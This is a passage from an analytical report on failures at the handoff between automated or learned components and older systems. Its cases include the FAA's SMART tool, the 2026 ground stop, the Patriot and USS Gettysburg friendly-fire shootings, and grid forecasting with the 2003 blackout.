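The FAA reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights since September, saving an average of 10 minutes and about 80 gallons of fuel each. One flight from Tampa to Dallas saved 42 minutes. These benefits are real but small, at fewer than four flights a day and 30 hours of flying time in total over the 50 days before the national launch. The published figures also cover only efficiency. They do not include how often specialists rejected a recommendation, how many recommendations turned out badly, or how the tool performed when its data was late or missing.

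Routing around storms is one case where the missing figures matter. Controllers currently close off storms in large rectangular boxes, which waste airspace because storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could use. SMART is supposed to help planners find those gaps. But the unused space in a box also gives some protection if a storm moves faster than expected. A route through a narrow gap depends on a fresh forecast, so the receiver needs the forecast's age, which matters much less with a box.

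#### The questions in Congress

Don Beyer, a Virginia congressman, called for the FAA to suspend SMART on the day it started (*Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA*, 2026). *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reported that a talk with FAA head Bryan Bedford had relieved some of Beyer's worries. But a week later, he and five other members of Congress still led a letter asking for a pause, according to Representative Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause* (2026).

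In a letter of 9 October, Representative Ocasio-Cortez and colleagues (2026) asked most of the questions an engineer would ask about a handoff, including how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage, and how much weight controllers should give its recommendations. They also asked whether controllers can override a recommendation after their local managers have accepted it, and whether anyone records the override. They cited research on automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on automated advice, especially when overworked. Several sources had told them that safety staff learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all.

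The members understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any wider use. Counted from 21 September, that period would have ended on 20 December, 40 days after the national launch. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that they had still received no substantive evidence that the FAA had properly validated the system. It also reports that they raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who questioned the system's pace. The lawmakers asked for answers by 30 November. The FAA declined to comment publicly and said it would reply to them directly.

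Nothing published links SMART to an accident or a near miss. The case against it is that evidence is missing, and some fears, such as the software taking decisions away from controllers, do not match its present role. Although SMART only advises, it still needs to be tested together with the people who act on its advice. The 737 MAX crashes showed that a safety assessment can fail badly when it assumes how people will respond.

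### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

Three days after SMART went nationwide, the FAA stopped departures across the United States. Radar and radio signals had become unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude traffic. The stop began at about 3:54 p.m. Eastern time, when more than 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and lasted more than four hours. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001, and cancellations affected an estimated 1.5 million passengers.

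This report excludes the nationwide ground stop on strong grounds, although many people suspected the FAA's new AI system, SMART, because the agency had just launched it. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) quotes Duffy's explanation that SMART has no connection to STARS or ERAM, the systems that show controllers where aircraft are. The agency's denial would not be enough on its own, but investigators have since found a different cause that explains the failure in some detail.

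MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports how FAA chief Bedford explained the nationwide ground stop to a House committee on 1 December. Technicians tried and failed to install a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, then tried again on 13 November. A fault in the main fibre-optic line kept the router from configuring itself properly, but a technician forced the installation through. That set off a cascade on a backup copper line, and a flood of messages spread through the network to the control centres. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) describes this as the preliminary root cause, so details may still change.

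The FAA's contractor, L3Harris, instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, and has asked the manufacturer to change the software. Better procedures for technicians might be enough if the installation was the problem, but if the routers are incompatible, even a careful technician could trigger the same flood somewhere else. Another new router, installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, had also malfunctioned, which gives the company's explanation some support. Both explanations could be true. The FAA has stopped installing new routers, according to *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure* (Richardson, 2026).

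On the night of the failure, Duffy said that recently installed digital equipment kept working while older analogue systems had problems. That may well have been accurate about what stopped working, but the flood came from a new device. The older parts of the network had handled traffic from older devices for years, but they had no adequate defence against a device that sent thousands of connection attempts, because nothing they normally dealt with behaved that way.

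This is a handoff failure even though no AI was involved. The router's output became the old network's input, and the network relied on an unstated limit on how many messages one device would send. Replacing the router with a learned component would not change the mechanism. An old system can be most at risk while engineers are modernising it, as the ground stop and the bank outages of the same week show. The backup line was part of the path by which the fault spread, so it did not help, for much the same reason that the UK's backup system had not.

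The trouble might have stayed in Arkansas if the network had limited the number of messages it accepted from any one device, or if technicians had been required to remove a device that failed to configure itself. Neither measure requires anyone to predict the exact fault.

### What regulators ask of learned components

Under the usual standards for aircraft software, developers write down requirements, build the software to meet them, and trace each part of the code back to a requirement. A trained network could receive millions of inputs, and no line of code corresponds to any one of them. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with a concept paper, whose second issue came out in March 2024. It covers learned components that assist people or work alongside them, and excludes those that keep learning in service.

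EASA extends the traditional process, which engineers draw as a V, with requirements going down one side and tests coming up the other. The new process is shaped like a W, because it adds stages for preparing the data, training the model and verifying it before the usual integration tests. As Christensen and colleagues summarise the requirements, a developer must:

- show that the model represents what it is supposed to have learned, with a numerical bound on how well it handles new inputs;
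- verify it against a formal specification;
- show that it behaves stably across its whole operating envelope, including rare combinations of conditions.

These demands would address several failures described above. Anyone writing a specification that covered the operating envelope should have had to consider the person carrying a box in the factory. Test results alone will not satisfy EASA when the range of inputs is large, because no finite set of tests can cover it. The ACAS networks are unusually well placed to satisfy EASA, since engineers can compare them with a table.

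So far the evidence comes mainly from less critical functions. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have fitted learned components into conventional processes up to level C for a few applications, including runway sign recognition. They consider standard verification methods insufficient for levels A and B.

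SAE International, a US standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are still writing the industry's own standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. Christensen and colleagues, who use its earlier designation AS6983, still called it forthcoming in August 2026. EASA opened a formal proposal on trustworthy AI for comment in November 2025. Until the standard is published, a company that wants to certify a learned component has no agreed list of required evidence and must settle much of what it needs to show with the regulator.

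General standards on AI may leave gaps too. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) examines ISO/IEC TR 5469, an advisory report on using AI in safety-related systems. The report describes a model that holds knowledge and a conventional algorithm that queries the model to produce, for example, a prediction. Ladkin compares this with a modified NASA F-15 research aircraft, in which a neural network adjusted the commands that a conventional controller sent to the control surfaces. The report's scheme does not fit that network, because its output was part of a command. The difference matters at a handoff because other software can decide whether to act on a prediction but has very little room to do so with a command to a control surface.

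Most of this does not apply to SMART, because it runs on the ground and does not fly an aircraft. A White House memorandum on federal agencies' use of AI may apply instead. The memorandum classes AI in traffic control systems as high-impact, so an agency must test it before use, have someone independent review an assessment of its effects, and train its operators. The October letter asks whether the Department of Transportation has classed SMART as high-impact and, if not, requests the written decision the memorandum requires.

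## Air defence: identification data that feeds engagement decisions

An air-defence crew must decide whether an object on its radar is an attacker or a friendly aircraft, and it may have only a minute if the object is a missile. The crew usually cannot see the object itself, only a symbol that software assembles from radar echoes, radio replies and data links. In 2003 and 2024, American crews fired on friendly aircraft that their systems had misidentified. No public finding on those shootings, or on two friendly-fire incidents in 2026, names a learned component, but a learned classifier added to such a system would depend on the same data.

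### From radar track to launch

Radar software joins successive echoes into a track, which gives an object's position, speed and heading. Classification software compares the track with stored rules for aircraft and missiles. For identification friend or foe (IFF), the system also sends the object a coded radio question, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. Friendly aircraft also report their own positions over data links. The software then displays a label for the object, sometimes with a recommendation to fire, and a person decides whether to fire under the rules of engagement. In automatic modes, the software can fire unless someone stops it.

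| Output | What the next stage assumes |
|---|---|
| Radar track | The echoes all came from one object |
| Class label | The rules suit the aircraft and missiles actually in the area |
| IFF reply or silence | The equipment works at both ends, and any reply is attached to the right track |
| Positions from data links | The link is working and the positions are fresh |
| Label or recommendation shown to the crew | The evidence behind it comes from separate sources |

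A valid IFF reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Silence is harder to interpret, because it could come from an enemy, a broken transponder or a fault in the equipment that asked the question. Suppose a fraction $r$ of friendly aircraft reply and hostile objects never do. By Bayes' rule, silence changes the odds that a track is hostile as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{silence})}{P(\text{friendly}\mid\text{silence})}=\frac{P(\text{hostile})}{P(\text{friendly})}\times\frac{1}{1-r}$$

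If the track's speed and heading alone suggest a 2 percent chance that it is hostile, the meaning of silence depends almost entirely on how well IFF is working:

| Friendly aircraft that reply | Silence multiplies the odds by | Chance that a silent track is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 67% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 5% |
| None | 1 | 2% |

A crew that assumes the first row applies when the second does will overestimate the danger more than tenfold. Repeating the query may not help, because a transponder without power cannot reply to any of them. Ten unanswered queries then provide little more evidence than one, just as the factory's twelve images of a person with a box provided little more than a single image.

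### The Patriot shootings of 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to its base, killing both airmen. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar transmissions, so the Patriot crew believed they were under attack. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the main public account, summarizes the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry.

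Patriot's programmed criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met them when it began its descent towards the airfield. The board concluded that criteria based on the known Iraqi threat would have been much tighter.

Lack of an IFF reply was one of the criteria for the label. The firing crew's procedure also treated a missing reply as a reason to fire, so one failed transponder could both contribute to the label and appear to confirm it. The board found that the Tornado's IFF had a fault its crew did not know about. The most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground staff had tested the encrypted mode, Mode 4, before the engines started, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight, but there was no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation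 during the mission. There was a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but the Tornado's crew did not know they needed it because they thought their IFF was working.

The battery's Mode 4 equipment worked, but nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although Mode 1 might not have helped if the Tornado's whole transponder had lost power.

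The battery was also operating autonomously, meaning that it was cut off from the wider air-defence network, though people were still involved in firing. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it contacted its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognize the Tornado as friendly even without an IFF reply.

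The crew had about one minute to decide. *The Cove*, an Australian Army website for professional education, gives the time from the first classification event to the aircraft's destruction as three minutes. Patriot crews trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the label as the Tornado's flight path changed. That change would probably have saved lives, unlike in Tempe, but the procedure discouraged waiting.

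The US investigation concluded that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence and followed its procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had complied with its rules of engagement. Apart from the transponder, there were few outright malfunctions, since the software applied its criteria and people acted on the result as they had been trained to.

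In early April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk, killing its pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). Much less is public about this case than about the Tornado. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, published a three-page summary of a classified report on Patriot's performance. According to the summary, one of the two aircraft had been classified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a tactical ballistic missile. The Tornado was classified as an anti-radiation missile, so the F/A-18 must have been classified as a ballistic missile. The summary does not explain how the software misclassified it.

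The board identified three wider shortfalls:

- Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Commanders tended to assume that Patriot, warships and radar aircraft shared their tracks and matched them up. The links and software needed for this did not exist.
- Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and crews had learned to trust its software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles amid 41,000 coalition flights.

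With about 60 Patriot units deployed, those flights gave batteries up to 2.5 million chances to observe a friendly aircraft. At that number, a fault that caused one shooting per million chances would cause two or three shootings on average. The real number was lower because no battery could see every flight, but with so many chances, a rule that had looked safe in tests could still kill people within a month.

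The same board called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened its assigned areas, with eight confirmed interceptions and one probable. At Dhahran in 1991, a Patriot battery had failed in the opposite way, by not firing at all. Making crews slower to fire therefore risks letting missiles through, but the board still recommended giving operators more control.

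Both shootings are precedents from conventional automation. The AI Incident Database lists them as incidents 444 and 445, with The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) among the supporting reports, but the UK inquiry describes criteria that people programmed. Neither official summary suggests that the labels came from a system trained on data.

### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

Early on 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. The Houthis, who control much of Yemen, had attacked the ships with drones and cruise missiles that night, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the first jet for a Houthi cruise missile.

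The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives the fullest account of its findings on equipment. The ship's IFF had several intermittent faults. It sometimes showed stale replies or failed to display replies in Mode 5, a newer encrypted mode. It also failed to match replies with tracks from a network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. A friendly jet could therefore reply correctly and still appear without a friendly identification.

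Other sources that might have exposed the mistake also had problems. Link 16, a data link between ships and aircraft, had been dropping out for weeks. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* explains that each aircraft uses the link to report its own position and identity. The Gettysburg had reduced its radar coverage while a helicopter landed, and a radar aircraft overhead was having equipment trouble.

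The sailors on watch did not know that IFF had stopped working. Marine Corps Times reported that investigators attributed the error partly to an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were fine. The watch team also believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, which would have made any approaching aircraft look suspicious regardless of its transponder signal. The two jets were tagged "unknown".

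U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names three contributing factors in the shooting: too little joint training between the cruiser and the strike group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the ship, and a lack of cohesion across the group. Forceful backup means that sailors speak up when they think a colleague or commander is making a mistake. The command's summary of the shooting does not mention IFF or Link 16.

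Good evidence supports this view. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. Its crew took no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen, and the carrier's air-defence briefing did not reach every unit. The Gettysburg's captain was surprised to learn that commanders had reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. If the crew had planned the mission with the pilots, they might have known which aircraft were still due back, and would then have needed a transponder reply less.

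Investigators also found that people had enough information to avoid the shooting. The Washington Times (2025) reported that "multiple data points" should have identified the jets as friendly. The investigation called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and criticized sailors throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology (Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, 2025). The strike group's watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after a voice call of "Stop shooting at us". Both missiles left the ship within about a minute, so a quicker order might at best have protected the second jet.

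The technical explanation is just as well supported. Navy officials told TWZ that the problem with matching IFF data also affected ships other than the Gettysburg, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, the combat system that connects these ships' sensors to their weapons. The Navy also introduced 15 training initiatives.

Both accounts involve the failure to report faults. Better training could have taught the watch team to distrust an IFF display that showed no reply, but only if someone had first told them that IFF was unreliable. A warning on the display could have done that, provided the team had practised responding to it. Either change would have been sensible on its own, and the investigation supports making both.

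The Gettysburg shooting is a precedent involving conventional automation. The published findings describe faulty software, failed links and human error, but no learned component. Because they are redacted, they are weaker evidence that no learned component was involved than the UK inquiry into the Tornado, which described the classification rules directly.

### The friendly-fire losses of 2026

On the second day of the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones were attacking at the time and that the cause of the incident was under investigation.

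Early speculation was that missiles launched from the ground had hit the jets. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing three people familiar with initial accounts, that one Kuwaiti F/A-18 had shot down all three jets with three missiles. TWZ could not confirm this but thought it was consistent with the damage visible in a video (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles*, 2026). AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* reported that Air & Space Forces Magazine had a similar account from its own sources.

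Binnie (2026) reported in *Iran conflict 2026* that Iranian pilots later claimed on state television to have caused the confusion by flying two F-5 fighters into Kuwait to attack a US base. The pilots have an obvious reason to claim credit. The official record has changed little since March. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three aircraft as destroyed by friendly fire and gives no cause.

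Nobody has said publicly whether the F-15Es answered IFF, whether the Kuwaiti side had their positions, or whether a ground controller passed a label to the pilot. Analysing a handoff requires these facts. If the pilot chose the targets alone, the chain was much shorter than a Patriot battery's, and software may have played little part.

On 4 December 2026, the pilot of a US F-16 ejected near the Strait of Hormuz and was rescued. Two days later, Central Command blamed "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft in a preliminary assessment (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Central Command said the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats and that a full investigation was under way. Iran's armed forces blamed another F-16, but a semi-official Iranian news agency gave a conflicting account.

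Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reported that a US official had confirmed that American forces fired on the jet. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, reported that it remained unclear whether anything had hit it directly. Central Command has not published the type of aircraft that fired, the weapon it used, or what its crew saw on their displays.

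The Pentagon announced on the same day that it would use "incorrect targeting" in place of "friendly fire". The new term describes the result but not the cause. It covers both a pilot who selects the wrong dot on a screen and one who selects the intended dot when it is mislabelled, but only the second case points to a handoff failure.

The causes of both 2026 incidents are still unresolved, and the official statements do not mention AI. This differs from the Minab strike, where AI's role is in dispute. It would be premature to treat either 2026 incident as evidence about learned components.

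### What a learned classifier would change

Suppose an air force replaces Patriot's written criteria with a classifier trained on recorded and simulated flights. The Tornado shootdown is the best argument for doing so. A few broad limits on speed, height and descent could not distinguish a returning aircraft from all the world's anti-radiation missiles. A classifier can weigh many measurements together, and might learn that an object that took off from a friendly base and is descending towards its runway is probably an aircraft. It could also give a probability instead of just a label, and could do both within the minute available to a crew.

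The Gettysburg case also offers some support. If the captain had several signs that the jets were friendly, software that combined them might have drawn attention to the contradiction. People under attack can fix on one explanation, so more human involvement is not necessarily safer. But the benefit would depend on which signs were available, because a classifier that relied mainly on IFF and Link 16 would have had the same gaps as the crew.

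A shortage of relevant training data is harder to overcome. On the 41,000 flights and nine ballistic missiles of the 2003 campaign, a classifier that called everything friendly would have been right about 99.98 percent of the time. Developers can add simulated attacks, but the classifier's performance then depends on how well the simulation matches an enemy trying to avoid recognition. The next war may also bring new aircraft, drones and routes that lie outside the classifier's operating envelope, and the classifier may not flag them as unfamiliar.

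Training can also build in an unstated assumption about how often friendly aircraft reply to IFF. Suppose the training data comes from exercises in which 99 percent of them reply. For the silent track described earlier, a well-calibrated classifier would report a 67 percent chance that it is hostile. If a fault at sea then cuts the reply rate to 60 percent, the true chance falls to 5 percent, but the classifier still reports 67. A commander who considers a missed missile ten times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft should fire when the chance is above about 9 percent (1 in 11), so the classifier's output would justify firing when the true chance is too low.

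Hand-written rules can contain the same mistake, as Patriot's did. But the British investigators could identify the criteria, see that they were too broad and recommend changing them. Engineers can't tell by inspecting a trained network how much a missing IFF reply affects its scores. They would have to test for this, for example by replaying recorded flights with the IFF replies removed and checking how the scores change. They could then give the classifier the current state of IFF as an input, or have it stop reporting a probability when IFF is faulty.

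A person at the end of the chain provides an independent check only if they have information from outside it. People approved the launch that killed the Tornado's crew, and people decided to shoot down the Gettysburg's first target. Both times, they had too little reliable outside information or failed to use what they had. A learned classifier would make this problem worse if crews trusted it more than the old rules, but it would help if its display showed which evidence was missing.

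### The US directive on autonomous weapons

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, set a minimum time for a decision, or require a person to approve every shot.

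The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, although software may find those targets, rank them and suggest when to fire. Autonomous weapons generally need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are certain supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle individually.

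Because the directive focuses on who selects the target, a learned classifier that only labels tracks would probably not trigger the senior review by itself, provided that a person still chose the targets. This avoids holding up every software update in a defensive system, but it also means that a component that strongly influences the decision can enter service without the scrutiny given to one that makes the decision.

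Other parts of the directive apply to both kinds of weapon and are more relevant to handoffs. Developers must test systems under realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and test them again if their operation changes, including through machine learning. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand and must give them feedback on the system's status. Showing whether IFF is working properly beside each unanswered interrogation would be a simple way to meet the feedback requirement. Aegis is decades older than the directive, and in December 2024 the Gettysburg's watch team was still making decisions without that information.

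## Power grids: forecasts that feed older planning and dispatch software

A grid operator acts on a demand forecast a day ahead and has several chances to correct it, while an air-defence crew may have only a minute to act on a label. Supply has to match demand from second to second, and a large power station can take many hours to start, so operators decide today which plants will run tomorrow. Machine-learning components are used in this process mainly to make forecasts, and the software and rules that use those forecasts are often much older.

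### From forecast to frequency control

Forecasting software estimates demand for each hour from the weather forecast, the calendar and recent demand. Scheduling software then picks the cheapest set of plants that can meet that demand. A separate calculation sets how much spare capacity, called reserve, to keep ready in case the forecast is wrong or a plant fails. During the day, dispatch software instructs the running plants to raise or lower their output. Between those instructions, automatic frequency control makes small adjustments. A shortage of power slows the generators and pulls the grid's frequency below its target, which is 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. The control system then uses the reserve.

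| Stage | How often it runs | Input it expects |
|---|---|---|
| Demand forecast | Hourly or more often | Weather forecast, calendar, recent demand |
| Choice of plants | Mainly the day before | One demand figure for each hour |
| Reserve sizing | Daily to yearly | A statistic of past forecast errors |
| Dispatch | Every 5 to 15 minutes | Current need for power, capacity of the lines, producers' bids |
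| Frequency control | Every few seconds | Measured frequency and power flows |

Every 15 minutes, dispatch software in the Nordic countries selects the best bids based on the available grid capacity, the bids in each area and how much adjustment each area needs, according to Finland's grid operator, Fingrid (2024). Such software usually works with single values. If a learned forecaster reports a range for tomorrow's demand, someone has to reduce it to one number before the next stage can use it.

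Frequency control responds to the measured imbalance and doesn't use the forecast, so a bad forecast can't make it respond wrongly. But it can only use reserve that an earlier stage set aside, and if too few plants are running, dispatch can't make up the shortfall either. The most consequential handoff is therefore from the forecast to the decisions about which plants to run and how much reserve to hold.

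### Lower average error, more shortfalls

A hypothetical grid has a peak demand of 20,000 megawatts (MW), and its operator keeps a reserve of four times the average size of past forecast errors. The old forecaster's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 500 MW, so their average size is 399 MW and the reserve is 1,596 MW. Demand exceeds the forecast by more than the reserve on 0.07 percent of days, or about once in four years.

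The operator then buys a learned forecaster. On 99 days out of 100 it is much better, with a standard deviation of 300 MW. On the remaining day the weather is unlike anything in the training data, and the standard deviation is 1,500 MW. With a reserve of $R$, the chance of a shortfall on any given day is

$$P(\text{shortfall}) = 0.99\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{R}{300}\right)\right]+0.01\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{R}{1500}\right)\right]$$

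where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a value from a bell curve lies less than $z$ standard deviations above the average.

| | Old forecaster | Learned forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 399 MW | 249 MW |
| Reserve under the rule | 1,596 MW | 996 MW |
| Chance of a shortfall per day | 0.07% | 0.30% |
| One shortfall every | 3.9 years | 11 months |

The average error falls by 38 percent, but shortfalls become four times as common. The rule sets the reserve at four times the average error, which was enough when errors followed a single bell curve, but nobody wrote down that the rule depended on that shape. Basing the rule on the standard deviation, which gives large errors more weight, would hardly help. The reserve would rise to 1,066 MW, and a shortfall would still occur about every 13 months.

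Keeping the old reserve of 1,596 MW would be safer but would still allow a shortfall about every two years. To return to one shortfall every four years with a fixed reserve, the operator would need about 2,200 MW, which is more than it held before it bought the better forecaster.

A more flexible receiver could keep the benefit. If the forecaster could identify unusual days in advance, the operator could hold 957 MW on ordinary days and 4,787 MW on unusual ones. The average reserve would be the same 996 MW, and shortfalls would be as rare as they were originally. This requires a reliable, calibrated measure of each day's forecast uncertainty, and a reserve rule that can accept that measure as an input. The operator would also have to find almost a quarter of peak demand at a day's notice, perhaps by importing power or paying factories to stop work.

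A trial could easily miss the problem. If unusual days occurred independently, a three-month trial would have a 40 percent chance of containing none. The actual chance is higher because unusual days tend to cluster, as when a cold spell lasts several days.

The problem can also appear months after a change of forecaster. ERCOT, the main grid operator in Texas, calculates the reserves it needs once a year. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, its 2025 review, says this can underestimate the need at times. If an operator with a yearly rule changed its forecaster in March, it would keep the old, larger reserve until the next calculation. The new forecaster would have months to build a good record before the operator used that record to cut the reserve.

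When the Nordic grid operators introduced automated balancing software in March 2025, they bought more automatic reserve because so many new tools and procedures were starting at once, according to Statnett's *Procurement of automatic Frequency Restoration Reserve (aFRR)* (2025). The same precaution would suit the launch of a learned forecaster, although this software was not one.

### The blackout of August 2003

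On 14 August 2003, a power failure that began in Ohio spread across eight US states and part of Canada and left 50 million people without electricity (Shepard, 2003, *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*). Two monitoring systems had stopped giving useful information hours earlier. Both were ordinary software, so the blackout is a precedent that did not involve AI.

The first system belonged to the Midwest ISO (MISO), which oversaw reliability across much of the region. MISO used a state estimator, a program that calculates conditions across the grid from live measurements and a model of which lines are in service. Other software used those results to check whether the grid could survive losing another line.

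At about 12:15, the estimator's results stopped matching the measurements. A line in Indiana was out of service, but nobody had yet set up the automatic link that would have updated the line's status in the estimator. To find the fault, an analyst switched off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes. The analyst corrected the line's status and got a good result by 13:00, but then went to lunch without switching the timer back on.

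Staff noticed at about 14:40 and restarted the timer, but the estimator failed again. Another line, in southern Ohio, had hit a tree and shut off at 14:02, and its status wasn't linked to the estimator either. A MISO operator mistakenly said the line was working, and the engineers spent another 20 minutes trying to solve the wrong model. The estimator returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the blackout became uncontrollable. The Ohio line had almost no electrical effect on the part of the grid that was failing, and contributed to the blackout only because its status was wrong in the estimator.

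The second system was the alarm software at FirstEnergy, the utility whose lines were failing. It stalled shortly after 14:14, and nothing notified the control room. The backup computer took over everything, including the stalled program, and failed 13 minutes later, much as the UK's backup flight-plan system did in 2023. Technicians restarted the main computer at 15:08, saw that its programs were running and believed they had fixed it, but the alarms were still frozen. Some paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew a flat line at the last valid reading.

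FirstEnergy's operators took the lack of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy. When a neighbouring utility phoned about a line that had briefly tripped, an operator who had no alarm for it dismissed the report. Three major lines then hit overgrown trees between 15:05 and 15:41. They were carrying only 44, 88 and 93 percent of their emergency ratings, although Shepard's account of the investigation stresses plant shutdowns and an overburdened grid. By 15:46, the only remaining hope was to cut off at least 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, but nobody did so.

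FirstEnergy's alarm system had no way to signal its own failure, unlike a temperature sensor whose current drops to zero when it breaks.

When MISO's estimator had the wrong model of the grid, it failed to find a solution, so engineers knew they had a problem. A neural network trained to do the same job faster would probably have returned a complete set of plausible voltages for the grid's old configuration. Anyone who replaces such an estimator with a learned program should keep a check that compares the new program's results with the measurements.

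### Learned forecasts in grid emergencies

The published accounts of the events below do not show that a learned forecast or controller helped cause a grid emergency or near miss, although other cases may have gone unreported.

#### The lockdowns of 2020

The closest example is New York, although the result there was a cost to the market and not a near miss. The state's grid operator forecasts demand with a combination of neural networks and regression models, so a learned component was supplying forecasts when the pandemic changed people's habits. Benatia and Gingras, in *Reaching New Lows*, estimated that demand fell by 3 percent across the state and 8 percent in New York City between March 2020 and February 2021. They found that abnormally large forecast errors added $15 million, or 23 percent, to the value of the real-time market, where participants settle differences from the previous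 day's plan.

Other grids had similar trouble. *Reaching New Lows* cites research showing that the average day-ahead forecast error at PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states and Washington, D.C., rose to 3 percent, its worst in recent history. In Italy, the cost of balancing the grid in real time doubled during the first lockdown.

Forecasting models look for patterns in historical data, as Aidan Tuohy of the Electric Power Research Institute explained in E&E News' *Power forecasters struggle to find grid's 'new normal'*, and the lockdowns had broken many of those patterns. PJM's Chris Pilong added that operators see only the total change in demand, not what people are doing. A model trained on data from before the lockdowns would tend to forecast too much demand, which leaves plants idle. That was probably less harmful than an equally large underestimate, which could have left the grid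 short of power.

In *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19*, Wang and Wang (2021) tested three deep-learning models on New York data. Using pre-lockdown weekends to simulate people staying at home made the forecasts more accurate. This simple, partial fix works only after someone has noticed that demand has changed and recognised what the new pattern resembles.

#### Nine minutes in India

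On 3 April 2020, India's prime minister asked people to switch off their lights for nine minutes at 9 p.m. on 5 April. Demand fell by 31,089 MW. The grid operator, POSOCO, had expected a fall of 12,000 to 14,000 MW because it assumed people would switch off only lights, according to a summary of its *Preliminary Report on Pan India Lights Switch Off Event* (2020).

According to the Indian think tank ORF, the estimate came from the previous Sunday's demand, which had risen by roughly 11,000 MW as households turned on their lights. The calculation was ordinary arithmetic with no documented learned component, so this case is another precedent. It assumed that people would switch off only their lights, and that assumption was at least written down. Social media messages had urged people to switch off every appliance, and the power ministry had issued a statement asking them not to.

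*9 Baje 9 Minute* (Jog, 2020) reported that the grid's frequency stayed between 49.70 and 50.26 hertz, and IEA's *India needs a resilient power sector* praised the national and regional operators for managing the event together. The operators had prepared to adjust supply quickly, so an estimate that was wrong by more than half did no serious harm.

#### Winter storms

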